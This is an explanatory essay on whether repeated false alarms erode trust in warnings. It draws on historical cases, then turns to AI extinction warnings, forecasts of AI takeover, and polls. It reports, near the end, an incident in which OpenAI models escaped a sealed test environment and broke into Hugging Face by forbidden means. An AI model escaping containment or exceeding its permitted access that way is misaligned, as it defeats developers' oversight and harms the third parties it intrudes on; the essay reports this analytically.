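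Both sides would expect a quiet New Year once the repairs were done, so it doesn't show which side was right. Better evidence that the fault was real and could hurt people comes from computers that nobody had repaired. Engineers could copy a system, set the copy's clock forward and see what broke. Some systems failed early, and in 1997 a Michigan greengrocer sued the supplier of its cash registers because they crashed on credit cards that expired in 2000. Repairers also missed some faults. In early 2000 a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them got the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

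It is hard to show that the Y2K bug would have caused a general breakdown if left unrepaired. Italy and Russia started repairs late and spent little, but had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that organisations which had done almost nothing also had few problems. These countries and organisations may have depended less on computers, or run software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. A firm with one broken program can also fix it fairly easily if everyone else's still work. Large banks and government offices would probably have had serious trouble without repairs, but the forecasts of collapse were probably exaggerated and some of the money wasted.

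People can better judge whether a warning was right, without waiting for the disaster, if they plan a test before making repairs. Suppose a company has 2,000 suspect systems and tests 200 of them, chosen at random, before repairing any. If 30 fail the test, the repairs will prevent about 300 failures. If none fail, the warning was probably wrong, at least for that company.

### What a quiet year should teach

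If nobody has removed the danger, a listener learns something from each year without a disaster, though it may be very little. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a disaster over the next ten years at 10%, a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and both think the risk is the same every year. The expert then gives three years without a disaster a probability of 96.9% (0.9 to the power 0.3), and the sceptic gives them 99.97%. Because these probabilities are so close, three such years shift the odds towards the sceptic's estimate by only about 3%.

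In general, if the expert gives a chance *e* of the disaster happening in some period, the sceptic gives a chance *s*, and it doesn't happen, then

new odds on the expert = old odds × (1 − *e*) / (1 − *s*)

The last column of the table is for a listener who begins by thinking that either of them is equally likely to be right.

| Expert's forecast | Sceptic's forecast | Quiet period | Fall in the odds on the expert | Chance that the expert is right |
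|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years | 0.1% within ten years | 3 years | 3% | 49% |
| 10% within ten years | 0.1% within ten years | 10 years | 10% | 47% |
| 90% within a year | 1% within a year | 1 year | 90% | 9% |

One year without the disaster cuts the odds that the confident expert is right to about a tenth. The cautious expert could repeat the same forecast every decade for about 220 years without a disaster before the odds on that expert fell as far. If the disaster happened within the ten years, the odds that the cautious expert is right would rise a hundredfold.

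A sceptic who treats three quiet years as a refutation is therefore making a mistake. But those years give the listener no reason to trust the expert either, because someone who knows nothing about the subject could have made the same forecast with as little risk of being proved wrong. The listener needs other evidence, such as early signs that the expert considers more likely than the sceptic does. If the expert gives an 80% chance of some early sign within three years and the sceptic gives 20%, and the sign doesn't appear, the odds that the expert is right fall fourfold, far more than they would from the absence of the disaster alone.

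A long period without a disaster can also be luck. Ardid and colleagues applied their eruption forecasts to Mount Ruapehu in New Zealand, where people ski and hike on the slopes. The only two eruptions in the period they studied were minor and hurt nobody, and by its end the precautions would have cost more than doing nothing. Ardid and colleagues attribute this result to good timing, since an eruption in the ski season could have killed many people.

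Silence can be a sign of danger. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Japanese fleet stopped using its radios, and American analysts misread the silence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies a mathematical model of an analyst's decision to warn and concludes that the silence was quite informative, because ships about to attack have a strong reason to stay off the air. The estimated chance of any particular attack was still fairly low, but the potential harm was so great that a warning would still have been useful to leaders.

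### An earthquake with a date

Iben Browning, a business consultant, confidently forecast a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 around New Madrid, Missouri, between 1 and 5 December 1990. He based this on the unusually strong pull that the moon and sun would exert on the Earth, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Not Even Once in a Blue Moon*. Nearly all seismologists rejected the forecast. Newspapers and television covered it so heavily that schools in several states closed. Reporters waited in New Madrid with satellite trucks, but no earthquake came.

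L. Erwin Atwood and Ann Marie Major questioned a panel of people about the episode and published the results in 1998. Afterwards, 46.7% said they would pay less attention to a future earthquake prediction and 16.7% said they would pay more, according to a summary in *Annotated Bibliography for Public Risk Communication on Warnings for Public Protective Actions* (Mileti, Bandy and colleagues, 2006). Atwood and Major also thought the news media had contributed substantially to this false alarm effect, though people didn't blame the media for it.

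This is one of the clearest falls in stated willingness to listen in any study of real warnings. After false tornado alarms, by contrast, most of Lim and colleagues' respondents said they would be more likely to listen. But it's unclear how many of Atwood and Major's respondents were making a mistake. Nobody can predict an earthquake to the week, so people who decided to ignore the next dated prediction were right. Ignoring seismologists too would be a mistake, because they had told the public that Browning was wrong. Respondents asked about "a future earthquake prediction" could have been thinking of either another dated prediction or a warning from seismologists.

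Browning had allowed a 50% chance that no earthquake would come, so by the rule above, the absence of one should only have halved the odds on his method. The method itself was a better reason for doubt, and people could have heard about its problems from geologists before December.

The scare may have done some good. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *December 3, 1990* credits Browning with making people in the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared. A family that strapped its water heater to the wall in November 1990 still had a safer house the next year. By 1998 residents weren't much worried about a major earthquake, according to a study by the sociologist John Farley that the Southeast Missourian (1998) reported. Eight years without a major earthquake could explain that as easily as Browning's failed prediction.

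### Two volcanoes

The US Geological Survey (USGS) was much more careful in May 1982. It issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard, the lowest of three levels of warning, for Long Valley, a huge volcanic crater in eastern California. Four earthquakes above magnitude 6 had struck there in May 1980, the valley floor had risen, and swarms of smaller earthquakes had continued, according to *Tilt measurements at Long Valley caldera, California, May-August 1982* (1982). But people in the ski resort of Mammoth Lakes first learned of the notice from a newspaper, before the USGS had released it.

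No eruption followed. The Los Angeles Times' *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn’t erupt in 1982* (2022) recounts that residents called the agency the "United States Guessing Survey", and that an estate agent told David Hill, who ran the monitoring, that somebody might put a bomb in his car. Dozens of businesses reportedly closed, and estate agents claimed sales had fallen by as much as half. Many people in the town blamed the notice, but it can't have caused all of these losses, because the United States was in a recession in 1982.

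The notice gave no date or probability, so nothing that happened afterwards could have shown it to be false. It advised people to do little more than pack an emergency kit and plan a way out. In January 1983, after another large earthquake swarm, the scientists came close to raising the alert level. Carbon dioxide from the magma later killed four people in the area, one in 1998 and three in 2006.

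The anger seems to have affected those giving the warnings at least as much as those hearing them. About two years after the notice, the USGS dropped its three-level system and declared that an eruption posed no immediate threat. The Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth* reports that Gary Flynn, a local politician, had lobbied hard for a change, and that some scientists who worked on the valley were unhappy with the change. The USGS director denied that the letters from Mammoth had swayed him.

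Flynn blamed the scientists for the town's losses but was confident they would give ample warning of a real eruption. He resented what the warning had cost, but he doesn't seem to have learned to distrust their forecasts. When the authorities built a second road out of town as an escape route, he took credit for having it labelled a "scenic loop" so that visitors wouldn't think about volcanoes.

The response was far more drastic at La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe (not the volcano of the same name on Saint Vincent). After a year of increasingly frequent earthquakes, it exploded on 8 July 1976, throwing out steam, ash and old rock. The main fear was that fresh magma was rising and would cause an eruption like the one that killed about 28,000 people on nearby Martinique in 1902. In August scientists reported that the ash contained fresh volcanic glass, which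 would mean new magma. On 15 August the prefect, who represented the French government, ordered about 73,000 people to leave.

Most of them stayed away for four to six months. The volcano exploded many more times, but the major eruption never came, and nobody died. The glass turned out to be from an eruption in about 1530. Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*, cite an estimate that the evacuation cost $342 million at 1976 exchange rates.

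They also record two very different forecasts. On 10 August John Tomblin, who headed a seismic research unit in Trinidad, put the chance that magma was present at 25%, and the chance of a large eruption if it was at 50%, which makes the overall chance one in eight. Six days later the prefect gave a probability of 1 in 10,000 that nothing would happen. If both men meant a large eruption, its absence was almost 9,000 times as likely under Tomblin's forecast as under the prefect's. The outcome therefore barely counts against Tomblin's forecast, and a one in eight chance of a disaster like Martinique's was reason enough to evacuate people.

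In 2007 a group of seven volcanologists judged how strongly the kinds of evidence available in 1976 pointed to an eruption. Hincks and colleagues calculated from their answers that at the end of that August there had been about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption and a 50% chance of no eruption. The volcanologists knew how the crisis had ended, but that should have made an eruption seem less likely to them. The evacuation was therefore probably a good decision, even though part of the evidence for it was wrong.

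The crisis may also have been a near miss. Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues (1983), in *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)*, call it a "still-born" magmatic eruption, meaning that magma moved at depth but never reached the surface. Another theory is that minerals had sealed off pockets of groundwater until the pressure blew them open, with no change in the magma, in which case the danger the prefect feared was never close.

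Some people on Guadeloupe still think the evacuation was unnecessary, and the crisis left a lasting distrust of scientists. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, give several reasons for this besides the fact that the feared eruption never came. Leading experts had contradicted one another in public, each presenting an opinion as the truth. The evacuation hastened the removal of the banana port from Basse-Terre, the island's capital, and people there felt abandoned. Many also suspected that officials had exaggerated the risk for political reasons. A better estimate of the odds from the prefect might have helped, but it wouldn't have made up for the loss of the port.

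### Climate deadlines

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe made since 1970. The predicted dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020. Forecasts made before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years ahead, and later ones put it 21 years ahead, so on average the predicted dates moved later as time passed. About 43% of the forecasts mentioned no uncertainty.

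Rode and Fischbeck point out that apocalyptic climate forecasts are "observed only in their failure". If one came true in the fullest sense, nobody would be left to record that it was correct, so even excellent forecasters of the end of the world would have a record made up entirely of false alarms. This defence covers only the most extreme forecasts, because most climate disasters leave survivors who can check what the forecasters said.

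Some warnings give a deadline for action, not a date for the disaster. When campaigners say that the world has twelve years to act, they mean that after twelve years it will be too late to avoid some later harm. If the deadline passes without enough action, it may take decades to find out whether the warning was right. People who expected the disaster in year twelve will already think it was wrong.

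Deadlines may work in the short run. Journalists widely described a 2018 report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, as setting a deadline of 2030, and some of the report's authors criticised that description. But a 2021 University of Central Florida study found that such deadlines may increase support for action, according to ENN. The study could not measure how the same people will feel in 2031, after the deadline has passed.

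Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts of catastrophe that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did. The public is therefore most likely to see the confident forecasts, which lose the most credibility if they fail. People may then hold those failures against scientists who made more careful forecasts.

They recommend that scientists regularly make smaller, shorter-term predictions, so that people can judge how good they are before having to decide about the large ones. Climate modellers already have such a record. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature from models published since 1970, and reported in 2020 that 14 were consistent with what happened, after adjusting for the difference between assumed and actual pollution. Their method can also be used to score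 other conditional forecasts, by replacing the assumed conditions with the real ones and checking whether the rest of the forecast holds. A good record on temperature doesn't prove that a model is right about the collapse of societies, which depends on much besides temperature.

### Israel in May and October 1973

Governments may also handle false alarms badly, even though they hear warnings from professionals, in secret and with more detail than the public gets. The usual example is Israel in 1973. That spring the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, and the army began a costly programme of preparation called Blue-White. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, doubted that there would be a war, and none came. The signs of an attack returned in the autumn. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) describes how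 David Elazar, the chief of staff, put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line on 5 October. The government didn't order a large call-up of reserves until the next morning, and Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon.

Ben-Yishai, in *Despite opening fiasco, Yom Kippur War ended in an overwhelming military victory*, argues that the May alarm mattered mainly because it strengthened Zeira's standing. Prime Minister Golda Meir and her colleagues set aside their own fears in October because he had been right in May. In the fable the villagers stop believing the boy who gives the warning, but here the leaders came to believe the man who said there was no threat.

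They gave him too much credit. Suppose Zeira had put the chance of war in May at 10% and the Mossad had put it at 60%. The absence of war in May would then multiply the odds that Zeira's judgment was better than the Mossad's by 2.25 (0.9 / 0.4), which is some evidence in his favor but too little to justify ignoring two armies at the border.

Historians disagree about whether May was a false alarm. Ben-Yishai writes that Egypt and Syria did plan to attack in May, but postponed the war because Syria wanted more Soviet tanks. If so, the Mossad was right about their intentions. Many Israelis have believed that Blue-White deterred the attack, which would make May a prevented war. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) rejects the idea that war was near. Based on the minutes of government and army meetings, it argues that Israel's leaders didn't think war was imminent either,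 and that they called up reserves for an Independence Day parade. They did order the army to be ready for war by the end of the summer, which was an accurate warning, but they ignored their own order when the time came. If this account is right, May can't have made the leaders lose trust in warnings, because they were never really alarmed.

Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues against sorting intelligence warnings into successes and failures. The May 1973 warning is hard to sort this way because it might have been correct, self-defeating or mistaken. The response to it, Blue-White, also proved useful. The army trained its reservists, formed new armoured units and built up its ammunition, and Ben-Yishai thinks this is why reserve units reached the front in October within hours instead of days.

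There are other reasons to doubt that a false alarm explains the failure. Military intelligence had long assumed that Egypt wouldn't fight until it could bomb targets deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt. Israelis were also overconfident after their victory in 1967, and leaders feared that a full mobilisation might itself start a war. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria in military intelligence thought that war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders didn't know this. Those analysts had also seen May pass without a war, and they still read the signs correctly.

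American analysts also predicted that there would be no attack, despite signs that a later official review called "plentiful" and "ominous", according to The Intercept (2023). The United States hadn't paid for a mobilisation in May. Its analysts may have deferred to the Israelis, so their mistake isn't fully independent, but it suggests that people could misjudge the signs in October without being tired of false alarms. The May mobilisation probably did make Israel's leaders more hesitant, but it was one cause among several, and perhaps not the largest.

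### Why leaders heed some warnings and not others

Leaders may also ignore a warning because acting on it could hurt them personally. The Cipher Brief argues that an official who acts on a warning that comes to nothing suffers visible consequences, while the blame for ignoring a true one is spread among many people. But leaders who ignore a true warning can also suffer personally. Zeira and Elazar both lost their posts after the 1973 war, and Meir resigned the following spring.

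People who issue warnings face similar pressures. On Guadeloupe, the volcanologist Haroun Tazieff insisted that the danger was low. He was right that there would be no great eruption, but his institute removed him as head of its volcano observatories during the crisis. In Italy, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn people adequately before a 2009 earthquake that killed more than 300, though an appeal court later cleared them. The Italian case gives advisers a reason to warn too often, but they also have a reason to keep quiet if they remember how Hill was treated at Mammoth Lakes.

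The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that in the best-known intelligence failures, the crucial mistakes were most often made by leaders, whose existing beliefs led them to discount what analysts told them. He was pessimistic about reform, partly because a more sensitive warning system would also give leaders more false alarms. Israel fits his account only partly, because the head of an intelligence service there held the mistaken belief most firmly. Famous failures are also a biased sample, because historians rarely write about the many occasions when a leader was right to ignore a warning.

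In *Warning about War* (2020), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto compare how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations responded to warnings about seven conflicts, including the Rwandan genocide of 1994 and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. They argue that leaders fail to act for more reasons than a lack of will, the common explanation. In their account, a warner has to persuade a particular official, and success depends on the kind of conflict, the political situation and the relationship between the two. Officials may distrust a warner who has a record of false alarms, but also one they suspect of campaigning for a policy or have never met. An official may act on a telephone call from an analyst who has been reliable for years but leave a better-researched report from a stranger unread.

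## The charge that AI risk experts have cried wolf

Critics say that the experts who warn about AI have a record of false alarms, and that they are campaigning for something, whether a new law or a higher share price. The warning has changed little since 2023. It is that companies are trying to build AI systems more capable than any person, that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably do what people want, and that the result could be human extinction.

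### Old alarms that came to nothing

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) compares such warnings to earlier predictions of catastrophe. He recalls that after the First World War a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, and that in 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was heading for a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Mueller says alarmists then moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and later to AI. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds failed predictions of famine and overpopulation.

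These examples show that eminent people can be certain of a catastrophe that never comes, so the eminence of the person giving a warning is a poor reason to believe it. They are weaker evidence that the warnings were unreasonable. If each of the roughly five dangers on Mueller's list had carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been a 59% chance of escaping all five. People may also have prevented some of them. Mueller approvingly quotes a New York Times editorial's argument that societies can restrain a dangerous invention once they decide to. If governments restrained nuclear weapons partly because people like Morgenthau had frightened them, his warning did some good even though his forecast was wrong.

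Lists of this kind also leave out the warnings that came true. Canadian MPs raised a similar objection with Malo Bourgon, who runs a research institute that has warned about AI for years. He agreed that many people who warned about past technologies had been wrong, but said that nuclear weapons turned out to be real and catastrophic, according to openparliament.ca.

Mueller makes a stronger point when he complains that someone who gives a 10% chance can claim in ten years to have been 90% right. Ten years would barely test the forecast, since the predicted event's failure to occur would lower the odds that the forecast is right by only about a tenth. So anyone deciding whether to believe it has to look at the reasons behind the number, or at the forecaster's other predictions. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real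 problems*, says nobody seems curious how Hubinger arrived at his figure, which looks to Ball "plucked out of thin air".

### Warnings as advertising

Another group of critics thinks the warnings help to sell AI. Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that if a technology can wipe out civilisation, customers will assume it can handle their emails. Companies hoping for a trillion-dollar stock market listing benefit from that impression. Serazio points out that Elon Musk and others gave much the same warning in an open letter in March 2023, before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, also thinks apocalyptic ideas feed the hype and help the industry raise capital.

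Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying. He thinks a warning can work as advertising even if the risk is real and nobody intends it to, so we can't use his argument to judge whether the warning is true. We also can't conclude from the order of events that the warnings attracted the money, because the products improved and revenue grew over the same years. And the advertising explanation doesn't fit well with the 2023 letter, which called for an immediate halt to the development of more powerful systems.

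Motives still matter when nobody can check a warning directly, because a listener should discount anything the speaker would have said whether or not it was true. A chief executive who calls his own product dangerously powerful may gain from the claim, while an employee who resigns to make it at least gives up a salary. Critics of the warnings have interests too. In 2023 the venture capital firm a16z compared people who warn about AI to the "Baptists and Bootleggers" of American Prohibition, the believers who wanted to ban alcohol and the criminals who profited from the ban. It suggested that anyone paid to stir up panic about AI was probably a bootlegger. But a16z invests in AI companies, so it stood to lose from the regulation that those people wanted.

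This accusation, like the suspicion that American terrorism alerts were an election tactic, doesn't depend on any earlier false alarm. If people trust AI experts less because of it, a better forecasting record won't restore their trust.

Ball believes that Hubinger and others are sincere. He mainly complains that talk of extinction distracts governments from fraud, deepfakes and other harms that AI already causes. If so, a false alarm would do harm even if it didn't reduce anyone's trust.

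### Forecasts with dates

A warning with a date is easier to check, and easier to mock if the date passes without the predicted event. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and, in the grimmer of two endings, kill most of humanity in 2030. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Kokotajlo and colleagues had picked a short date to frighten people, and raised the concern that they would exhaust their readers and end up crying wolf. One of the scenario's writers replied that the date had been an honest estimate, and that the forecast had since slipped by about a year, to even odds by the end of 2028.

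Some people who share this worry expect the danger to arrive eventually. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that premature claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, may lead people to ignore AGI when it arrives. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has also worried that forecasts of AGI arriving soon could discredit the cause of reducing AI risk when the predicted dates pass without it.

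The title of *AI 2027* invites this charge because readers can easily take it as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still have only, say, a 20% chance of being right, but a reader who remembers only the title won't know that 2027 was meant in this sense.

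The forecasters have since moved their dates in both directions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. In November METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. From this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers at some point in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

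That month Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, went further and said AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

Forecasters should change their dates as evidence arrives. But the public may notice only that the date keeps moving, as it has in some forecasts of climate catastrophe. If 2027 passes without the predicted events, critics will have a famous example to cite for years.

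### Has any forecast of catastrophe failed?

Defenders of the warnings often ask critics to name one credible expert who predicted an AI catastrophe by a date that has now passed, and they get few good answers. Critics mention GPT-2, an early text generator that OpenAI at first held back in 2019, but the company was worried about misinformation and similar misuse, not extinction. The 2023 letter gave no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google that year to speak freely about the risks, expected AI to surpass people in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say his forecast has failed until 2043.

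This is a fair reply to anyone who says events have proved the experts wrong. But the record is clean partly because the experts made so few forecasts that could have failed by now. The public also hears their proposals, which can sound like alarms. In 2023 a non-profit called The Future Society proposed outside audits, and a commitment to pause if necessary, for models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations. Meta had already released a model above that threshold. Although a proposed rule isn't a prediction, people who have watched such models do no great harm can reasonably conclude the threshold was too low. Some defenders accept that the charge of crying wolf will be fair if no AI capable of overpowering humanity has appeared by about 2035.

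Others reply that repeatedly warning of a possible danger is different from repeatedly predicting disaster. In one analogy, a man takes larger and larger doses of an untested drug while a friend tells him each time that the next dose might not be safe. He survives 100 mg, 250 mg and 500 mg, decides that his friend is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Surviving the first three doses didn't prove the friend wrong, because the friend had never said that any particular dose would kill him.

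Both sides can find support in this story if we add some numbers. Suppose the friend plans for ten increasing doses and thinks there is a 50% chance that one of them will be lethal, with each equally likely to be the first lethal dose. The first dose then has a 5% chance of killing the man. After three safe doses, the chance that any of the planned doses is lethal has fallen from 50% to 41%, so the man is right to be somewhat less worried about the drug in general. But the chance that the next dose kills him has risen slightly, to 5.9%, because the remaining danger is spread over fewer doses.

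The result assumes that all ten doses are equally likely to be the fatal one. If the early doses were the most likely to kill, surviving them would be much more reassuring. With AI, people disagree about whether there is a fatal dose and where in the sequence it would come. The argument also doesn't show that the friend has any insight, because giving the same warning before every dose doesn't help the man work out which one to refuse.

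### Right about capability

A third reply is that the warners' forecasts have done well where they can be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Only company leaders tended to overestimate it, and they did so slightly.

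Todd included his own misses. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. In a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median answer was that AI wouldn't solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important ones. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who had predicted this, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

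Todd has argued since early 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2030, so he had some stake in the result, but he and the other forecasters had recorded many of these numbers in advance. His findings seriously weaken the charge that experts exaggerate AI's capabilities, though they don't show that the experts are right about its effects on people. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

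Suppose an expert sees a 50% chance of extremely capable AI within ten years and a 20% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, which makes the overall risk 10%. A sceptic puts the chances at 5% and 2%, for an overall risk of 0.1%. If such AI arrives next year, the expert's overall estimate should rise to 20% and the sceptic's to 2%. The expert has won the argument about capability, and the sceptic now has much more reason to worry. But their estimates of the harm still differ tenfold, and the arrival of the technology hasn't settled which of them is right.

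The historian Rutger Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, blurs this distinction. He contrasts the warners' record with that of Ed Zitron, a critic of the industry, and cites a check of 26 of Zitron's predictions that found all but one wrong. Kokotajlo, by contrast, predicted in 2021 that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by 2026. But Bregman is comparing an unusually bad forecaster with an unusually good one. He also says the world is five months ahead of the warners' "scariest predictions". It is ahead on how much AI speeds up AI research, whereas the scariest prediction in *AI 2027* is that AI will release biological weapons in 2030.

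| Forecast | What it concerns | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Capability | Far too low (94% by September) |
| Surveyed AI researchers: a major open mathematics problem solved around 2054 | Capability | About 28 years too late |
| *AI 2027*: pace of measurable progress | Capability | About 75% of the predicted pace in July |
| Most forecasters: no large effect on jobs or output yet | Economic effects | Correct |
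| Christiano: AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months | Harm | Unresolved until November 2027 |
| Hubinger: over 10% chance of extinction within ten years | Harm | Unresolved until 2036 |

The closest thing to an early test of the harm forecasts came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, blames poor security. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet, and its staff could have shut the model down at any time if they had been watching. The episode supports the warning that an AI may pursue a task by means its developers have forbidden, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people could stop a more capable AI.

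### A hundred million views

If earlier alarms had made people stop listening, each new warning should attract less attention than the last. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Within days the post had over 100 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Nick Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with posts about two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first two days.

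Attention had fallen by more than 80% in under two years by February, but seven months later it had risen a hundredfold. A researcher who stopped counting in February might have published this decline as a cry-wolf effect. View counts are also a crude measure, because they show how widely a post spread but not how many people believed it. Someone who came to laugh at Coxon counts the same as someone who was frightened.

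Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the jump. One is that the public had turned against the industry for other reasons. Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of people in one survey were worried about electricity prices. The other is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Hubinger and two other safety researchers at Anthropic also publicly backed Coxon, support that most earlier warners lacked. The earlier alarms may even have helped by making the idea familiar.

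Politicians reacted quickly too. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported. By early November, according to Reuters, he had said he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. He may have been responding to the warnings or to voters, and we can't tell from either remark whether he trusts the experts.

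Polls show that many Americans are worried about AI, and were before Coxon resigned. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports a September 2026 Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings of such an outcome. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of that month, 73% said they were concerned about a threat to human survival.

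These figures do not show a rise from 53% to 73%, because "likely", "moderate risk" and "concerned" mean different things. A person can be concerned about something they think is unlikely.

People also want something done. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% said in October that AI was developing too fast, and 86% in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. SmarterArticles finds it strange that people who fear extinction keep using chatbots, but that isn't a good test of whether they believe the warning, because giving up a chatbot would do almost nothing to reduce the risk. Support for safety standards is closer to what the experts are asking for.

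None of this isolates the effect of earlier alarms. The headline results measure fear of AI, not trust in the people who warn about it, and someone can fear AI because they distrust everyone who works on it. The results also don't separate people who remember the warnings of 2023 from people who first heard of the danger in September 2026. A better study would measure the same people's trust in AI experts before and after the end of 2027, and compare those who had heard of *AI 2027* with those who hadn't.

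## Which findings carry over to warnings about AI

Nobody has yet tracked the same people across successive AI warnings, so any estimate of a cry-wolf effect for AI has to draw on other dangers. Warnings about AI differ from tornado or missile alerts in several ways. The table gives a judgment on each difference and on the quality of the evidence for it.

| Feature | How warnings about AI compare | Cry-wolf effect | Evidence |
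|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Frequent since 2023, mostly through the news | Likelier, though strictly it would be warning fatigue | Weak |
| Seeing the outcome | Most are unresolved, and a few have dates | Less likely until a date passes, then likelier | Moderate |
| Cost of responding | Small for the public, large for AI companies | Less likely among the public | Moderate |
| The source's interests | Some warners may profit if people believe them | Distrust is likelier, but false alarms don't cause it | Fairly strong |
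| Listeners | Officials matter more than households | Unclear | Weak |
| Visible progress | AI keeps improving and has had accidents | Less likely | Moderate |

### Many warnings, few results

Ukrainians responded less as air-raid alerts accumulated, but responding to each alert meant going to a shelter, while a headline about AI takes a few seconds to read. Polls show no clear sign of fatigue with AI warnings. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that concern about AI's risks seemed to have grown in the few earlier surveys that repeated the same questions. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. About 60% of people in various polls were worried about losing control of AI, but some polls showed less concern about AI's harms. They also found that very few people searched online for "AI extinction".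 Until 2026, most people may not have heard the warning often enough to get tired of it.

Until the forecasts can be checked, people can't easily learn whether AI experts are reliable, and they are unlikely to see a warning come true, which could restore any lost trust. It's also unclear whose record they should judge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, puts it at effectively zero. Several decades without a catastrophe would count heavily against Yampolskiy but only slightly against someone who said 10%. A listener who remembers only that "the AI experts" were wrong would distrust both, just as some people around New Madrid may have blamed seismologists for Browning's failed earthquake prediction.

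### Who pays and who gains

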